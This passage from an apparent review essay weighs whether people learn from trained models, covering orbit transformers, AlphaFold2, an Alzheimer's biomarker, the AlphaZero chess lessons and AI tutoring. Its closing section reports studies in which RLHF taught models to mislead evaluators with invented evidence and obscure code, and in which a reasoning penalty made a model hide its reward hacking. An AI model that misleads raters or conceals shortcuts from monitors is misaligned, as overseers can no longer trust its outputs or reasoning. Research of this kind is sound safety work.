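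In the simplest version of the probe, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both leave the walker at position 2, so a network that tracks position should treat these sequences alike in any task that depends only on position. Vafa and colleagues created such a task by randomly labelling each position 0 or 1, then retrained the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this 100 times and computed two scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and 0.68 for separating sequences that end in different places. In its original task, however, the step it ranked as most likely was always legal.

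For orbits, six numbers take the place of the walker's position: the relative position and velocity of two bodies, each with two coordinates, and their two masses. These six numbers are called the state, and Newton's laws determine the rest of the orbit from them. The probe then has four steps:

1. Take 100 orbits and calculate a new quantity for each, which is a weighted sum of the six numbers with randomly chosen weights.
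2. Retrain a copy of the transformer to predict this quantity from the coordinates. Repeat with new orbits and weights until there are 100 retrained copies.
3. Train an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly, on the same 100 datasets.
4. Run the copies and the oracle on the same new orbits. For each pair of orbits, compare how far apart the oracle's predictions are with how far apart the transformer's are.

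If the transformer generalised from the state, the two distances would match, but they matched poorly. It often treated two orbits alike when their states were far apart, and differently when their states were nearly the same.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how well the network could predict force. When they retrained it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions and got five formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that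 used the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that no simple law describes the network's predictions, rather than that the network contains five laws of gravity. All the samples came from one retrained network, and a search for formulas returns a formula even when none fits well.

Part of the task was also impossible. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the network couldn't infer the mass from its coordinates. To reduce this problem, the formula test gave the network the force at two points on each test orbit. If the force is 8 at distance 1, it must be 2 at distance 2, whatever the masses are. Training another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, also reduced the problem.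 The results were nearly the same, and the formula this time was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn to group positions by which moves can come next. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat different positions alike when they allowed the same legal moves, and their original loss did little to penalize this. A network that scores low on the probe can still have learned something useful. The training raised a transformer's accuracy at a new task, saying which colour had more pieces, from 75 to 96 percent, even though its probe scores were no better than those of a transformer without that training.

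### Did the retraining erase the physics?

In a February 2026 reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that the retraining had destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, with the weights chosen by computer to match the known force as closely as possible. They then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

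| Where the force estimate came from | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the coordinates alone | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Network with its last layer retrained | 0.65 |
| Network with every layer retrained | 0.05 |

The probe did much better on the network's internal values than on the coordinates, so the network had apparently done part of the force calculation. Retraining weakened its internal record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it is a weaker explanation for the failure on the 9,000 simulated systems, whose stars varied tenfold in mass.

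Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. The correlation for the gas's energy was only about 0.2 with a linear probe, but 0.71 after full retraining, because the retraining had taught the networks the answer.

The two orbit studies are compatible because they tested different things. Internò and colleagues showed that the network contains information about force, while Vafa and colleagues showed that it makes little use of this information when it learns a new task. For microscope AI, the information matters more, since people would do the reasoning. But the probe's estimates were off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula recovered from them contained Newton's 1/r² plus a leftover term that Internò's team treats as noise. The team also knew to look for force, whereas someone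 studying an unfamiliar subject would not know which quantity to look for.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the first network had failed, starting with its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a bin's location from its list had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions so imprecisely can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

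Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates instead of bins. Small errors now built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The team therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct such errors. These networks predicted better than those trained on bins. What they learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

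Newton's laws require only two. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement exactly. Gravity adds the final term, which depends on the planet's current position. Kepler's method instead fits an ellipse to many past positions and follows the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the forces and the measurements of the ellipse.

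| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions made more accurate long-range forecasts, even though they contained a less accurate record of the forces. Liu and colleagues think they forecast better because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Choosing between these networks by test score would therefore have favored Kepler's account over Newton's.

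The study doesn't show that a network can discover Newton's law without help. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. They also gave every star the same mass, so the network didn't have to infer masses.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues measured forecasts and physics separately. They trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits and varied what the networks had to learn. One of their measures was angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet circles its star, so any drift in it is an error. They built the geometry of pairs of bodies into one network. Adding a second training objective, on how the network's internal values change over time, reduced the drift from 0.61 to 0.53 but more than doubled the forecast error, from 0.063 to 0.144.

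The added objective worked better in a network that used positions relative to the star. Christou and colleagues retrained each network on 25 known forces per orbit and compared the directions of the predicted and true forces, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is a right angle. The score rose from 0.337 for a plain network to 0.544 for the relative one with the added objective. The predicted forces were still far from Newton's law, and the higher score comes from a single training run. The test also relied on retraining, so Internò and colleagues' objection applies to it.

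Models trained on images and video show similarly mixed results. *NewtPhys* (2026) reports that small decoders attached to image models could still estimate the direction of gravity when its strength differed from the Earth's. Their estimates of its strength were far off, because they had learned only from scenes with the Earth's gravity. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models trained to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. It adds that a video that breaks a physical law doesn't prove the model has failed to learn that law.

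### A network built to give an equation

Researchers had already recovered Newton's law from a neural network, though they had designed the network for that purpose. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained it on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data gave each body's position and velocity at half-hour intervals.

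Their network treated the solar system as 465 pairs of bodies. For each pair, a small neural network took in the distance and direction between the bodies and produced an arrow representing the force. To predict a body's acceleration, the larger network added up the arrows for the forces on it and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body. Under Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so this number played the role of the mass. The design also made the forces within each pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires.

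After training, the team applied symbolic regression to the small network. The search tried more than 100 million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The best one was Newton's law of gravitation. The adjustable numbers matched the true masses to within about 9 percent on average. When the team replaced the small network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent.

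The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose forecasts began to drift after a few months. In this case, simplifying the model improved both prediction and explanation. The formula should hold at distances far outside the training data, where the network is unreliable.

This success depended on assumptions that Lemos and colleagues built in, including two of Newton's laws of motion and the fact that physics works the same way in every place and direction. They say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. Because of their design, they also knew which part of the network would represent force, whereas Internò and colleagues had to search a general-purpose transformer for it. The method suits fields where researchers already know what kind of law they want and lack only its exact form.

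### What AlphaFold2 learned about proteins

In biology, researchers often lack a known law to compare a model with. AlphaFold2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* divides the problem of protein folding into three questions:

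- **The folding code:** Which forces between atoms make one shape more stable than the others?
- **The folding mechanism:** By what path does the chain reach that shape so quickly?
- **Structure prediction:** How can a computer work out the final shape from the sequence of amino acids?

AlphaFold2's main loss function measures only the gap between predicted atom positions and those found by experiment. A model could reduce this loss to zero without representing anything about the path a protein takes as it folds. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* says that structure prediction may be solved but how a protein folds is not. *Entropy-Enthalpy Compensations Fold Proteins in Precise Ways* raises the further question of why folding depends so strongly on water and temperature. AlphaFold2 takes neither as an input, so it can't show what happens when they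 change. Boge counts AlphaFold2 as a tolerable mismatch because its users know about these limits.

The model might still have learned something about the folding code. AlphaFold2 uses a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together in the final shape. Gambhir and colleagues call AlphaFold extremely difficult to interpret, but point out that its designers built this relationship into it.

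A living cell can fold a protein without records of its evolution, because the forces between atoms move the chain towards a shape with low energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, give evidence that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which assigns lower energy to more stable shapes. They think AlphaFold uses the evolutionary records to find roughly the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes, and the energy function to judge the shapes there. They show that the learned function can rank candidate structures by quality, which supports this view. If they are right, training on final shapes alone taught the model part of the folding code.

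A function can rank a protein's final shapes correctly and still be wrong about how the protein reaches them. Suppose a protein can take only three shapes.

| Shape | True energy | Learned energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 10 | 10 |
| Half-folded | 14 | 6 |
| Folded | 0 | 0 |

The folded shape is the most stable in both functions. In reality the protein has to cross a barrier of 4 units to reach it, which slows the folding, but the learned function has no barrier. Someone who used it to study the mechanism would expect the protein to fold more easily than it does.

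A later study, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, suggests that AlphaFold's energy function has this kind of limit. It tested whether AlphaFold could predict which proteins bind to one called LC8. AlphaFold's scores correlated with the strength of binding in experiments, which supports the idea that it learned an energy function. However, the study concludes that this function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima, the low points that correspond to stable shapes. Folding starts with an unfolded chain, far from the minimum, so the function is least trustworthy for the steps that matter most in explaining how a protein folds.

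People could also mistake the order in which such models learn for the order in which a protein folds. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that the team behind OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold2, examined its model during training and found that separate runs tended to learn in a similar order, beginning with a one-dimensional representation of the protein. This order describes how the network improved over many training examples, so it isn't evidence of how a real protein folds.

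### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

The orbit studies looked for a law that was already known. In January 2026, the company Goodfire reported a possible discovery made by examining a model's internals, in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA, including short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The data also included methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's internal values to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The classifier worked well, but nobody knew which properties of the fragments it relied on.

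Goodfire first trained probes to find out what information the model's internal values contained. The probes could accurately recover a fragment's length and methylation, but were less successful at recovering where in the genome it came from. The probe results didn't show which information the classifier used.

Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal values. Like the autoencoder in the particle physics study, it learns to rebuild its input, but only a few of its many features can be active at once. This restriction often produces features that people can match to a recognisable property. Goodfire estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output and found that nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of its performance. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation,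 but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

Finally, Goodfire built a classifier that people could read. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features. About 124 of them would pass a conventional 1-in-20 significance test by chance even if none had any connection with the disease. Goodfire therefore repeated its selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the features selected at least 90 times. Eleven remained, and Goodfire used them in a logistic regression, the same simple kind of model that the pneumonia project had tried.

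The company tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate study and reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.78. The pneumonia and particle physics studies used the same measure. Here it is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly.

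Goodfire compared fragment length with two kinds of evidence that earlier studies had used, methylation and the cell types the fragments came from.

| Features in the classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length is so wide that the true value could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It also overlaps heavily with the other intervals, so a test on 25 people can't establish that fragment length is the best of the three signals. Goodfire acknowledged that its samples were small and said that validation in larger groups was under way.

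Goodfire describes inspection as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, a modest claim that the study supports. Researchers were already using fragment length to look for cancer, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without inspecting Pleiades. But there were many other signals to try, and the inspection gave Goodfire a reason to start with fragment length.

### Why a useful feature need not be a cause

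Goodfire also warns that fragment length may predict the disease only because of a confounder, a third factor related to both. Suppose clinics stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and the longer storage broke the DNA into shorter pieces. Fragment length would then help the model predict who had Alzheimer's, but the difference in length would come from storage rather than the disease. The sparse autoencoder would find the same feature whichever was the cause, because it shows what the model uses and has no information about how the blood was stored.

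The separate test group provides some protection against storage effects, since different studies may handle blood differently. Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease. But a fault in how the Alzheimer's studies collected their samples might also be absent from the Parkinson's data. Researchers could settle the storage question more directly by splitting each person's blood sample, storing the halves for different lengths of time, and comparing the fragments.

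*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world, and describes mixed results from other biological models. In models of protein sequences, sparse autoencoders have found features that match binding sites and other structures biologists already knew about. In models of single cells, however, the internal patterns show which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Two genes may be active together because a third switches both on, in which case blocking one would not affect the other. These models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a cell's genes.

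Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on extracting explanations from trained models and should design models around mechanisms from the start. The contrast between Lemos's network and Vafa's supports this conclusion. But Internò's results suggest that ordinary training can sometimes produce part of the explanation, at least for people who know what to look for.

Even a signal that really comes from the disease may not be a cause of it. If Alzheimer's changes how brain or immune cells die, fragment length could help doctors diagnose the disease. But the fragments would result from cell death, so a drug that changed their length in the blood would not save those cells.

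## Whether people learn from models in experiments

Goodfire's inspection of the Pleiades model produced a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease, but the study didn't test whether anyone understood the disease better afterwards. To find out whether people learn from a model, researchers have to test the people as well as the model.

### Michie's criterion

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, which he called weak, strong and ultra-strong. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong standard also requires the system to output what it has learned as symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, the system must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study only the same data.

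King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the ultra-strong standard makes explanation an empirical question. For example, the asthma rule was readable enough to meet the strong standard, but only an experiment could show whether doctors who read such rules judge patients better than doctors who study the records themselves.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) made Michie's idea measurable. One group of people studies some examples, and another group studies the same examples with explanations based on what a program learned from them. Both groups then answer new questions without the explanations.

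explanatory effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

If the groups score 70 and 60 percent, the effect is 10 points. A negative effect means the explanations did harm. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people could not work out a concept from examples but could apply it correctly after reading the definition a program had learned.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that harmed

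The 2020 study used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands, each with three territories that hold one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The team hoped the disguise would stop people from relying on their experience of the original game. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had shown no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played well.

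A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, you make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other. To win in three moves, you first make exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, and then apply the two-move rule.

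Ai and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They analysed results from 58 people whose starting scores were close to average, 29 in each group. Everyone answered 15 questions, studied nine examples, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the same questions. In the results, p is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect.

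| Moves needed to win | Result for people who had explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No clear effect |
| Two | Better choices than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Worse choices than before the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Michie suggested that people can understand only programs with the right balance between how much they must remember and how much they must calculate, a range he called the "human window", according to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022). Ai's team proposed a similar "cognitive window" with two limits. Using a rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it, and the rule must be short enough to learn. The rule for winning in one move fails the first limit because following it just means making the winning move, which people would have looked for anyway.

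For the second limit, the team treated learning as a search through all the rules that a person might consider. The number of possible rules is

(m × p^(1 + j))ⁿ

Here m is the number of templates for a line of a rule, p is the number of basic concepts, j is the maximum number of conditions in a line, and n is the number of lines. In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra line multiplies the number of possible rules by 32.

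| Lines in the rule | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

The rule for three-move wins has seven lines. In writing, online participants rarely described more than two of them, and university students rarely more than four. The team concluded that people had learned only part of the rule and that this made their choices worse. The explanation is plausible, but the team estimated the limits from answers in the same experiment, so the good fit isn't an independent test. The analysis of students' scores also included only nine people, too few to confirm the harm.

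Online participants who had received explanations wrote 37 answers about two-move wins, and only 2 of these stated the rule well. People may have learned to choose better moves without being able to say why the moves were better. This would count as success under Michie's criterion, though a teacher might not consider it one.

One possible remedy is to teach complicated rules in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* points out that reusing concepts already learned makes the remaining rule shorter. By the formula above, each line a learner already knows divides the number of possible rules by 32.

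### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The Island Game has simple rules that an expert could have written down without a computer. The goal of microscope AI is more ambitious: to teach people things that no human expert knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

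AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The team looked for concepts that might explain why it preferred one continuation to another. They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve something difficult. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and several worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that met this condition at every step:

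v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ is the network's internal values in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is its values in a worse one. The dot means multiplying each internal value by its weight in v and adding up the results. This gives a score that is at least as high along the plan AlphaZero preferred as along the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team also kept the weights small in total, which pushes most of them to zero and removes irrelevant information.

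To check the method, they applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. The condition held on new examples 99 percent of the time for types of piece on the board, 92 percent for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76 percent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

Many of the concepts found in AlphaZero's games were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. Before training, the student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To measure how much of the improvement came from the concept itself, they trained a second student on random positions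 from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

The test for novelty compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. From each set, the team calculated the main patterns in the network's internal values. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of these patterns:

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

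A concept passed only if this score was positive regardless of how many patterns the team used. The filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original ones passed both tests. The score is only a proxy for novelty, because a concept can be rare in a sample of human games and still be familiar to a grandmaster. The team acknowledges, for instance, that one idea in its main example, provoking a weakness with a bishop move, also occurs in human play.

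Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages below are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the other, and the numbers of extra puzzles in the last column are based on these counts.

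| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to e3. One grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, this player explained how the advanced pawn would help White attack. The player's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. In one of the new solutions, the player again forced an enemy piece into a worse position before starting play elsewhere. This is better evidence of understanding than the scores alone, because the player could explain a move and use a related idea in a different position.

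Another concept involved valuing space on the board above material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards because Black could keep an extra pawn. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

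The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved without the lesson. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They could also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often plays strange moves. Testing them on a concept they had not studied would have helped rule this out, as the random positions did for the student network.

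An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays far better than people, but a player who agrees with it more often doesn't necessarily play better. AlphaZero evaluates moves as if the opponent will play perfectly, while a grandmaster may do better against another person with a safer or more confusing move. Researchers would need the players' results in later games to find out whether the lessons helped.

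It's also unclear how much inspecting the network helped. The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, which chess players have long studied with ordinary programs. The researchers used the network's internal values to decide which puzzles to group together. Comparing them with puzzles a good coach had chosen from AlphaZero's games would show whether the internal values added anything. Still, the study shows that a superhuman program's way of choosing moves can be close enough to human thinking for experts to follow some of its unfamiliar plans.

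### Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice

People also hope that readable models will help them catch errors, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, such as floor area, and others one with eight. Some could see how the model weighted its inputs, while others saw only its predictions. The models were functionally identical, so differences between groups came from what people saw.

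Participants who could see inside the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as overvaluing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

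The doctors had an easier task than the participants in the apartment study. They knew the subject and were judging whether a rule they read made sense, whereas the participants were not property experts and had to estimate a price. How well people can predict a model's output is therefore a poor measure of how well they can catch its errors, even though both abilities could count as understanding the model.

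### Explanations written by language models

Writing explanations by hand takes an expert's time, so Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate it in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). A program learned rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, language models turned the rules into plain English, and other language models judged the explanations.

Each circuit had one faulty gate, and participants had to choose the test that would reveal the most about its location. The best test divides the possible faults into equal halves. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller part, the information that a test provides, in bits, is

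−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For eight possible faults, this gives the following values.

| How the test divides the faults | Information |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |

The same strategy works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list. Participants answered questions about circuits, pipes and lists to test whether they had learned a general strategy or only something about circuits. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied without explanations, 62 received explanations written by the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts.

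The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits, pipes or lists. Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, people with the experts' explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those without explanations, which is a large effect, and 0.97 higher than those with the AI-written explanations. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, they chose the subgroup by a single answer, and each group had only about 19 people on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that short explanations work, though it is a good reason to run another trial.

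The AI judges' scores predicted these results poorly. The judges scored the AI-written explanations higher than expert-written explanations from earlier experiments, even though some of those expert explanations had helped people learn. For one task in the circuit lessons, several of the highest-scoring explanations made the serious error of ignoring how the circuit was connected, which human experts caught before the trial. Ai and colleagues think the AI-written explanations failed because they were too long for the difficulty of the task, which the judges did not penalise.

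### Doing a task with AI and learning from it

These experiments gave people explanations to study. In everyday use, people more often ask an AI system for help with a task, and they may or may not learn from it. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) therefore distinguishes what people achieve with assistance from what they can later explain or do under stated conditions.

Shintani illustrates the difference with molecules that bind to a protein. Suppose one kind of molecule attaches and detaches at a rate of 1 per second, and another does both at 10 per second. In each case half of the binding sites are eventually full, so an AI system that fits a model to the final amount could choose either set of rates and still match the data. A student who understands why the final amounts are the same would know to measure earlier, while a student who only copied the fitted curve would have no reason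 to. After a twentieth of a second, about 5 percent of the sites would be full in the slow case and 32 percent in the fast one.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with only their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, or with a tutor version of GPT-4. For the tutor version, teachers supplied solutions and common mistakes for each problem and instructed the model to give hints without giving the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

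| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook only | Exam score, compared with notes and textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat interface | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both systems seemed to work very well if judged only by practice scores. Many students with the ordinary interface had simply asked for the answer. The tutor version prevented the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it didn't raise exam scores. Students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the ordinary interface did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

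*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar experiment with programmers. They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz afterwards, people who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for those who had not, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it. This difference in time was not statistically significant.

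How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who handed over the coding, or relied on the assistant to fix their errors, averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Three other ways of working went with averages of 65 percent or more:

- asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves
- asking for an explanation along with the code
- having the assistant write the code and then asking questions until they understood it

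People who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, behind those who handed over the whole task. But each group had between two and seven people, who chose for themselves how to work. Those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn, or better programmers. If so, telling everyone to work that way would help less than these averages suggest.

Using AI can also improve people's results on a test taken without it. Shintani cites a study in which undergraduates who used an AI tutor designed for particular physics lessons scored higher on a test straight afterwards than students in an active-learning class. The tutor's design may explain why this study found better results than the other two, though the subject, the students and the comparison groups also differed. Shintani points out that a claim about lasting knowledge requires a later test. All three studies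 tested people soon after the lesson or task, so they don't show how much people remembered months later.

### Explanation as a target of training

If only some explanations help people, a developer might try to train a system to produce those. That requires a way to score explanations, and the obvious score is whether people approve of them. Developers already train language models this way. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

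In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Of every 100 wrong answers, people accepted about 24 more than before for the questions about texts, and about 18 more for the programs.

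Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. In the text task, they had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried. Without a time limit, participants might have caught more of these errors, but the people who rate answers for AI companies also have limited time.

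Replacing human approval with AI judges' approval would not obviously help. In the circuit study, the judges' approval would have rewarded long explanations that taught people nothing, including some that were wrong.

A developer could instead read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, and penalise the model when this text shows it doing something wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released product, in which such a penalty affected a model's written reasoning. The problem in that run was reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut that the developers did not intend. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

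| Change over the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in its output rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

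In a comparable run where the score could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though the evidence comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

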